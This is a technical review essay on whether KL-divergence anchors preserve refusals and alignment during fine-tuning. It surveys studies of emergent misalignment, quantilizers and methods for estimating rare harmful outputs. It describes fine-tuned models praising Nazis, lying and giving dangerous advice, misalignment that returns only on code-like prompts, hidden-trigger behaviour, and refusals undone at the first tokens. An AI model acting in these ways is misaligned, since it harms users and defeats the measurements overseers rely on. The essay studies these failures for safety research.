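In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 using reinforcement learning on human preferences, with a KL penalty anchoring it to a reference model. Its scores on several academic benchmarks fell despite the penalty. Mixing a small fraction of GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage reversed these losses better than raising the KL coefficient did, because it trained the old skills directly. A larger coefficient only restrains the model further on the new prompts. Adding the pretraining data also roughly preserved the model's performance on safety and human preferences.

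More recent results are mixed. The KL penalty gave no consistent protection in Luo and colleagues' vision-language experiments, although their 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy over five tasks of 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it. The model reached 67.3% when they instead used their own penalty on selected weights.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested a KL penalty while training four instruction-tuned models on unlabelled documents, either 5,000 invented news articles or 3,226 biomedical documents. Ordinary next-token training lowered one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on mathematics. Adding the KL penalty left the drops in instruction following, mathematics and programming about the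 same.

Training on the new documents did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Knowledge and general reasoning, which post-training had barely changed, declined little. Refusals also come largely from post-training, so they may be among the more easily damaged behaviours, but Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't measure them.

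### From benchmark scores to refusals

That pattern makes the benchmark averages a poor guide to alignment. Three of the six tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used measure common sense or general knowledge, which come mostly from pretraining. If one test fell by 12 points and the others held steady, the average would fall by only 2. Their average includes TruthfulQA, and Chen and colleagues' average includes the two safety datasets, so neither overall correlation measures an alignment property alone. Even a separate safety score can miss a rare change, because it is an average over prompts.

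A small divergence does give a guarantee if the developer measures it on the right prompts. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on forgetting that, for a refusal rate, takes the form

change in refusal rate ≤ √(D/2)

where D is the forward KL over whole responses to the harmful requests. At D = 0.02 nats, the refusal rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, where refusals fell from 90% to 50%, D was 0.37 and the bound is 43 points, close to the true change of 40. At 2 nats or more, the bound rules out nothing. Divergence on maths questions doesn't appear in the formula at all, so a small value there guarantees nothing about refusals.

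*DataShield* (2026) describes a method for identifying harmless-looking training examples that weaken safety. After supervised fine-tuning on the examples rated least risky, the model's responses to a set of harmful requests stayed very close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The bound would lead us to expect this, but it is a much weaker claim than the claim that divergence on the training task predicts safety.

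Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, plotted safety against divergence more systematically. They gave Qwen models of four sizes and a Mistral model safety training, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions to school maths problems, with no anchor. Safety scores fell as the per-token KL grew, and the larger models lost less. Most runs ended with a per-token KL below 0.3, and above that the models also stopped being helpful.

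Models with the same KL divergence did not always lose the same amount of safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a form of safety training designed to withstand later changes. Across 48 fine-tuning settings, a Mistral model trained this way kept a higher safety score than one with standard safety training, even at comparable divergences. A KL threshold calibrated on one model may therefore be wrong for another that behaves just as safely at the start. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different measure of drift. Two of its runs moved almost exactly the same distance, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

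In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested refusals with an anchor in place. They continued pretraining two copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model, one on ordinary web text and the other on text about harmful requests and how to correct unsafe replies. After identical instruction tuning, the two models scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Both then learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, through reinforcement learning with checked answers and a KL penalty toward the instruction-tuned model.

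The two versions learned the arithmetic equally well, but the one with the web text lost far more of its refusals. The penalty did not keep the refusals intact, even though the task had nothing to do with harmful requests. The web-text version also lost more refusals when Lu and colleagues instead trained the models on preference labels with DPO, which also measures change against a frozen reference model. Refusals fell by an average of 32 percentage points in the web-text version and 24 in the other across three sets of harmful requests. The starting models' refusal rates did not predict this difference.

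There seems to be no comparable study of honesty. The nearest measure in these experiments is TruthfulQA, which tests only whether answers are true.

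## Does an anchor stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on subjects that the training data never mention, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the original figures at 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the users in the training data explained that they needed the insecure code for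 a security course.

Other narrow fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, cars and personal finance, and by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

These experiments test an anchor's effect on alignment properties most directly, because the damage is large and researchers measure it on prompts outside the training set. However, nearly all of them use supervised training on answers written to be harmful, so they apply less directly to training without labels. Wang and colleagues' harmful datasets include incorrect maths answers, which a majority vote can also reward. But those answers came from a model instructed to get them wrong, and mistakes a model makes without such an instruction may not have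 the same effect.

### Anchored training on four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine or security. Each model trained for one pass over 5,400 examples. In the anchored runs, they used the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same harmful examples.

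A judge model then scored answers to 24 general questions (eight questions, each in three formats) for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The same judge also scored answers to held-out questions on the training subject, to measure how well the fine-tuned model had learned the harmful behaviour in its data.

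| Model and training data | Broad misalignment, no anchor | Broad misalignment, anchor | Trained behaviour, no anchor | Trained behaviour, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| 7B, legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| 7B, medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| 7B, security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| 32B, code | 4.2% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 23.2% |
| 32B, legal | 40.8% | 5.8% | 31.3% | 7.7% |
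| 32B, medical | 35.4% | 2.5% | 64.3% | 37.7% |
| 32B, security | 40.8% | 2.9% | 25.3% | 6.3% |

In all eight cases the anchor removed at least 85% of the broad misalignment. The judge would not have counted gibberish as misaligned, but incoherent answers from the 7B model also fell, from 22.7% to 2.3% after the legal data, so gibberish does not explain the improvement. The anchor did not fully restore the original behaviour, since the 7B model's misalignment rate before any fine-tuning was only 0.08%.

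Each of these scores comes from a single training run. For the 7B model and the legal data, the paper reports two results at the same coefficient, with broad misalignment of 2.2% and 3.0%. This difference is small compared with the fall from 25.3%, but it would matter in a close comparison between two defences.

### What the anchor costs

The last two columns of the table show the main cost. The anchored models learned much less of what their data taught. Nobody wants a model to give bad legal advice, but Kaczér and colleagues use it as a stand-in for any narrow behaviour that a customer might want and the original model lacks. Their results for the 7B model at different coefficients show how the two effects trade off:

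| Penalty coefficient | Medical data: broad misalignment | Medical data: trained behaviour | Legal data: broad misalignment | Legal data: trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

An anchor could reduce misalignment simply by slowing training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually grows as a model fits its harmful data more closely, so a model that learns less should also misbehave less. With medical data, the anchor seems to do more than slow training, because a coefficient of 0.03 cut broad misalignment by about half while the trained behaviour stayed as frequent as without an anchor. With the code data, the same coefficient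 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the trained behaviour almost intact. In the three advice datasets, however, the coefficient needed to remove 90% of the broad misalignment also suppressed the trained behaviour.

To measure how much the anchor hinders learning of harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which symbols change meaning, such as swapping plus and times. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7B model's scores on the three altered versions from 0–1% to 30–38%. With the anchor, the scores stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%. On the version with normal symbols, the anchored model scored 48.2% and the unanchored one 37.0%.

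These zeros are lower than we would expect from the objective alone. Suppose the training data always use a token that the reference model gives a probability of one in a thousand. If the loss and the penalty are both averaged over tokens, the best policy at a coefficient of 0.1 still gives that token a probability above 90%, for either direction of KL. So either one pass through the data was too short to reach that policy, or the penalty was effectively stronger than its coefficient suggests, for instance because the code summed it over tokens.

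Coefficients are hard to compare between studies for the same reason. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model picks up traits from another model's outputs. In that study, a coefficient of 0.5 lowered misalignment only from 29.6% to 26.3%. Lowering it to 3.6% required a coefficient of 5, which also reduced task accuracy by 12.3 points.

The arithmetic exercise is an extreme case, because it requires the model to contradict something it has already learned. A more realistic test used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, the model fine-tuned without an anchor scored 41.6%, and the anchored one scored 44.6%. An anchored model may therefore learn new information much more easily when it doesn't conflict with what the model learned before.

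Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on school maths, averaging three runs for each setting. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without an anchor, to 87.7% with β = 0.1 and to 78.3% with β = 0.3. With β = 1 it fell to 61.3%, below the starting accuracy. Because the task was harmless, these runs show only how much the anchor limits learning during reinforcement learning, not whether it would prevent misalignment.

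### Anchoring on ordinary tasks

Most fine-tuning data aren't deliberately harmful. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to maths or programming problems, then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and willingness to accept correction. They tried the KL penalty on two 3-billion-parameter models. Without it, 112 measures of behaviour shifted by an average of 4.68 percentage points. The average shift was 4.26 points at a coefficient of 0.05, 3.80 at 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. The number of measures with a statistically clear shift fell from 32 to 13.

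The penalty reduced good changes as well as bad ones. Across the four models in the study, supervised training without an anchor improved 28 of 60 combinations of model and measure and worsened 30. Pulling the model back toward its starting point therefore prevents about as many improvements as harms. When the training data is harmful, nearly every change on general questions is for the worse, so the same pull looks much more valuable.

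### Penalising internal features

An anchor can also penalize differences between the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. Kaczér and colleagues tested one such anchor, LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between activations at every fifth layer. They compared it with interleaving, which mixes safe examples into the harmful data. The table gives results for the 7B model, with interleaving enlarging the dataset by 5%.

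| Defence | Legal: broad misalignment | Legal: trained behaviour | Medical: broad misalignment | Medical: trained behaviour | Arithmetic with plus and times swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Feature penalty | 26.8% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Random safe examples | 2.3% | 21.2% | 4.4% | 52.0% | 28.5% |
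| Selected safe examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

The feature penalty made almost no difference to broad misalignment at any of the five strengths tried, from 0.01 to 1. But it also left the trained behaviour unchanged, so it probably wasn't strong enough to restrain the model at all. This result is weak evidence against feature penalties in general.

A more selective feature penalty did work. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified 20 internal features that could switch misaligned behaviour on and off in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then penalised training only when it pushed those features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six harmful subjects, this removed 93% of the broad misalignment and reduced the trained behaviour by only 4%. An ordinary KL penalty, tested on the same subjects at coefficients up to 1, also reduced misalignment, but for a similar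 reduction it usually weakened the trained behaviour more.

### Mixing in safe examples

Interleaving safe examples protected the 7B model about as well as the KL penalty and interfered much less with learning. Kaczér and colleagues got the best results by leaving out refusals and choosing safe examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Choosing examples this way requires training some misaligned models first. In models fine-tuned on the security data, random examples raised the share of incoherent answers from 19.4% to 26.1%, while selected examples lowered it to 14.9%.

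The ranking was less clear in the 32B model. With 5% selected examples, broad misalignment was 7.9% after training on the medical data and 5.7% after training on the security data, compared with 2.5% and 2.9% under the KL penalty. With 50% selected examples, broad misalignment fell below 0.5% on all four datasets, and the model kept most of the trained behaviour.

In one version of interleaving, the original model answers general prompts and those answers go into the training set, so no person has to write or check them. This is a kind of anchor, because the average next-token loss on text sampled from the original model equals the forward KL from that model plus a constant. Training on the answers therefore penalises divergence on the general prompts. With 5% of this material, the 7B model's broad misalignment was 2.5% after training on the legal data and 4.5% after the medical data, with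 no loss of the trained behaviour. The standard KL penalty in the same study covered only the harmful examples, which may be why protecting behaviour elsewhere required suppressing so much of the trained behaviour.

However, a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still give them often on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. With 90% insecure code and 10% safe conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The safe conversations had mostly made the misalignment depend on the prompt.

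Safe training after the harmful training has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 safe examples were enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with code-like prompts after 10,000 safe conversations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, in which a few safe examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

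Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether an anchored model would also misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data. It plausibly would, since Kaczér and colleagues' anchored models still gave harmful answers on the subjects they had trained on. The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment emerges. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment rates dropped significantly when the same content was recast from requests for advice into coding tasks, or vice versa.

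### Why the misalignment can return

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) examines why ordinary training on one harmful subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on other subjects too. Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a model on one harmful subject and used a KL penalty to limit changes in its behaviour on others. The model became misaligned only on the trained subject, so a narrow solution exists. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable, and a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

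A model with two weights can show how fine-tuning on bad medical advice leads to bad advice on other subjects. Suppose g affects advice on every subject and n affects only medical advice. The log-odds of bad advice rise by 2g + n on medical questions and by 2g on others. Both kinds of bad advice start with a probability of 0.1%, and training raises the medical log-odds by 7.5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so g rises twice as fast as n.

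| Training | g | n | Bad medical advice | Bad advice elsewhere | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1.5 | 64% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Penalty on other subjects | 0 | 7.5 | 64% | 0.1% | 7.5 |
| The same, then more training without the penalty | 2 | 8.5 | 99.6% | 5% | 8.7 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the penalty's effect can be temporary. In the second row, the penalty has held g at zero, but g still has twice as much effect as n on medical advice. If training resumes without the penalty while the model still has something to learn from the medical data, g starts to rise again.

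The type of anchor also matters in this example. A KL penalty on other subjects directly restrains g. A KL penalty on the medical data depends only on 2g + n, so it is the same for the first two rows and can reduce bad advice elsewhere only by reducing bad medical advice too. A penalty on distance in weight space, such as L2-SP, would be smaller for the broadly misaligned model, which moved less than half as far. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on the training data did somewhat better than this simple example suggests, since at low coefficients it reduced broad misalignment without weakening the trained behaviour.

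Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to help the model settle on a different solution. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none was meaningfully better aligned than the others. This fits the idea that ordinary training tends toward the general solution, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

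Keeping the penalty on may not be enough either if it covers only part of the mechanism. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite a strong penalty on the 20 features, even when they froze every layer after the penalised one. They found new features that controlled misalignment in the resulting model, and penalising both sets kept the rate lower. An output penalty can't be evaded in quite this way on the prompts it covers, but it doesn't directly limit what the model does on other prompts. Kaczér and colleagues trained for only one pass, so their results don't show how well a KL penalty would work over a longer run.

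Nadaf's experiments suggest that the tendency towards broad misalignment is present before any harmful training begins. In an untouched 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf identified a small set of activation directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Adding these directions to the model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. Blocking them throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also eliminated the behaviour the data were meant to teach.

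Nadaf also tried to edit the tendency out of the weights after harmful training, then injected the original directions into the edited model. It became misaligned again at the same amount that makes an unedited model misaligned, so the edit had not removed the tendency. Results may differ between datasets. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, blocking a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a version of the same model trained on medical advice more misaligned.

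If Nadaf's result holds for other models, any anchor of this kind can suppress the misbehaviour only while it is part of training. The reference model behaves well, but it already contains the directions that harmful training strengthens, so a penalty that pulls the trained model toward it won't remove them. If a later round of training drops the penalty, the same data can pull the model toward broad misalignment again.

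## How can behaviour change greatly on rare inputs while the divergence stays small?

The KL penalty can stay low throughout training while behaviour changes drastically on a few prompts, because it is an average in which each prompt counts in proportion to its frequency:

average KL = Σ p(x) × KL on prompt x

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gives the model an opening to do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files. The reference model does it with probability 0.0001, and training raises that to nearly 1. The divergence on this prompt is ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, which is very large. Because such prompts are so rare, they add only 0.00009 nats to the average, too little to notice in an estimate from samples. But a billion prompts would include about 10,000 of them, and training would raise the expected number of times the model deletes files from about 1 to nearly 10,000.

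The measured contribution will usually be even smaller, because a training set of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing this prompt. If the prompt is absent, the change adds nothing to the measured divergence. A developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

In theory, rarity alone doesn't weaken the anchor's protection, as the formula for the best policy showed. But protection can fail on prompts that the training set leaves out. It can also fail on rare prompts because all prompts share the same weights, and the Fisher weighting gives rare ones little influence. Models with hidden triggers, which behave normally until a particular phrase appears, show that behaviour can look unchanged on ordinary inputs and be completely different on others.

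### How far one event can rise

Averaging over prompts is part of the problem, but even on a single prompt, a rare response can become much more common while the divergence stays small.

To find the limit, sort all the responses into those where some event happens and those where it doesn't. Let p be the event's probability under the reference model and q its probability under the trained model. The total KL divergence is the divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions, plus whatever divergence remains inside each group. The remainder can't be negative, so

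KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The two sides are equal when training changes only how probability is split between the groups and leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. The best policy does this when the reward depends only on the event, so a policy can reach this limit.

If an event has a reference probability of one in a million and the budget is 0.1 nats, the right-hand side reaches 0.1 when q is about 1.2%, so the event can become about 12,000 times as common. The natural logarithm of 12,000 is about 9.4, but the formula multiplies it by q, which gives only about 0.11. The second term brings the total down to 0.1.

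Pinsker's inequality, which gave the earlier bound on refusal rates, is very loose for rare events because it does not depend on the event's original probability, p. The earlier chi-squared bound on safety scores is much tighter because it is proportional to the event's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.001 for a one-in-a-million event.

| Size of the budget | KL budget, exact limit | KL budget, Pinsker's inequality | Chi-squared budget |
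|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 76% | no limit | 0.3% |

*Highest probability that an event can reach from one in a million*

The bottom row is a realistic KL budget, since Ziegler and colleagues used it as their target for positive sentiment.

A budget of 0.1 means different things for the two divergences, so the columns don't show that one penalty is always better. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the trained model's outputs, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If the event's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the density ratio for that event is 10,000. The KL divergence is then 0.08 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

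*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds on this difference. It proves that when a policy is trained on a fixed set of human preference labels, a KL penalty is too weak to stop it from overfitting to errors in the reward. With a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed depends on how well the reference model's samples cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas standard methods need enough data to cover every policy that training might reach. The theorem is about learned rewards, not rare harmful acts, but both problems arise because KL uses the logarithm of the density ratio, which stays fairly small even when the ratio is huge.

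In the file-deletion example, the chi-squared divergence on the rare prompt is about 10,000, which adds 0.1 to the average. That is over a thousand times the KL figure and might be noticeable. The prompt still adds nothing if it is missing from the training set.

### Capping the density ratio

A stricter rule caps the density ratio of every response. If no response may become more than twice as probable as it was under the reference model, no event can either, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in which it happens. The one-in-a-million event could then rise to at most two in a million. If the cap held on every prompt, the file-deleting model would delete files at most twice in a billion prompts.

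A policy under this cap can have a KL divergence of up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is seven times the budget under which the same event could rise to 1.2%. A policy with a larger divergence can therefore be safer, so a developer can't rank two models on rare harms by comparing their KL divergences.

The quantilizer, an older proposal for limiting AI systems, has the same cap. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top share. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so each action in that group becomes ten times as probable and every other action gets probability zero.

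The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the expected cost of sampling from the trusted distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including harms that nobody thought to measure. Among all policies with that guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. The guarantee limits the probability a policy can give each action, so the best policy gives the top-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

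*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

The best policy under a KL penalty is sometimes a quantilizer. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy approaches Dymetman's filtered reference model as β shrinks, and that model is a quantilizer whose share is the reference model's success rate. For a majority-vote reward, the success rate is the fraction of the reference model's responses that give the winning answer. If that fraction is 40% and the same answer keeps winning, no response can become more than 2.5 times as probable. In theory, then, voting on a maths question can't make a one-in-a-million outburst common on that question. Real networks can miss this optimum, as the runs that collapsed to a single number did, and the bound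 doesn't cover other prompts.

More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and if the only rewarded event has a one-in-a-million chance, its probability rises to 2.2%. To guarantee by this bound that no response's probability more than doubles, β must be at least 1.44, far above the values developers use for reasoning tasks.

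They avoid such values because these would also limit useful gains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), citing Taylor, discusses methods that limit optimisation and says they would probably lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they restrict everything the system does. For example, a cap of 2 can at most double a success rate. The AIME gain that Zuo and colleagues got from majority voting would have needed a cap of at least 3.1. Going from 1% to 90% on a hard problem needs a cap of 90, which also allows any harmful response to that problem to become 90 times as common.

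A cap also inherits the reference model's faults. If the reference model gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, a cap of 10 allows the tuned model to give it up to half the time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. A language model makes a new choice at every token, so the increases multiply when the cap applies to each token. With a cap of 2, the probability of a 20-token response can rise by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million response almost certain. To limit rare responses, the cap has to apply to the whole response or, for an agent that takes many steps, to the whole sequence of steps.

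### A few tokens can carry the change

Divergence can also be concentrated in a few tokens of a response. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with either a refusal or "Sure", and the rest of the answer follows from that first token. The reference model starts with a refusal 99% of the time. Training lowers this to 1% and changes nothing else. The divergence is 4.5 nats, all of it at the first token. Averaged over a 500-token response, it is 0.009 nats per token, which would look like a minor drift in style.

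Refusals in real models have a somewhat similar structure. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its response. If someone forced the response to begin as if complying, the model often went on to comply. They also found that fine-tuning undid refusals largely through changes at those same early tokens, which is the argument for penalties that weight them more heavily.

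Later work on a different kind of training also found the largest changes near the start. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares language models before and after reinforcement learning with checked answers. Two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote solutions to AIME problems. One had been trained with DAPO, which has no anchor, and the other with SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. At each token, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model's next-token distribution and the original model's. This measure averages the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture and can't exceed 0.69.

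The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, so reinforcement learning left most next-token choices nearly unchanged even without a penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The divergence under reinforcement learning was highest on average near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end.

The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. The original model wrote each solution, except that the trained model chose the token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. In a second test, the trained model wrote the solutions and the original model chose the tokens at those positions.

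| Trained model and test | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, its tokens put into the original's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, the original's tokens put into its text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO, its tokens put into the original's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, the original's tokens put into its text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

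*Accuracy on the 2024 AIME*

Replacing about 30 tokens erased everything that SimpleRL had added. The replacements were mostly plausible, and a reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. A per-token average can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model's overall behaviour has changed. These tests used mathematics, so they don't show that a refusal depends on equally few tokens.

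Training rarely promoted tokens that had a low probability under the original model. Where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at those positions had an original probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

Rare behaviour can still become much more common, because a rare response can consist entirely of ordinary tokens. A response that depends on ten token choices, each with a reference probability of 25%, has an overall probability of about one in a million. If training raises each of those probabilities to 90%, the response appears 35% of the time, although no token becomes even four times as probable. The total divergence is about 6 nats.

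Jensen–Shannon divergence also changes little when a rare token becomes much more likely. If a token rises from one in a million to 1%, the divergence at that position is only about 0.0035, which would count as low in this study. The main results leave out the least likely tokens at each position, although the team reports the same pattern with estimates of the full distributions. A rare token may therefore become thousands of times more likely at a position with almost no measured change.

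### Estimating rare behaviour directly

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that rare behaviour is unchanged, so a developer has to measure the behaviour directly. Plain sampling is slow because an event with a probability of one in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get past refusals. They took one response to each request by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random responses to each.

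| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column probably includes some false alarms, because another model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The judge can't have made errors that often on Phi-4 or Olmo, which scored well below 63%, but the exact figures still deserve some caution.

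Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer samples by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations. They weight each harmful response by its density ratio, the real model's probability of that response divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works poorly if the unsafe version's harmful responses are of different kinds from the real model's.

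Their results on rewording cast the most doubt on an anchor's protection. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the Llama 8B model's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Plain sampling can't confirm a figure as low as one in 8 million, but it did confirm that the worst paraphrases produce harmful answers. A low divergence on one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence about another wording.

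A developer also wants to know about prompts that the test set doesn't contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a bad response for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of prompts. The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the constant is 2/3. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

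Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, mostly for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for that task, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the tail of the scores rises smoothly. If behaviour jumps from harmless to harmful on some prompt, with nothing in between, the ten highest test scores won't show it in advance.

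Some methods search for prompts that cause failures, then correct their estimates for having searched. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, and finds that the failure rates of models all scoring above 99.9% can differ by a factor of 2.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often finds no triggering input for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. Another, based on the model's activations, tends to overestimate the probability of these events. In a safety test, a false zero is worse than an overestimate because it makes the model look safe.

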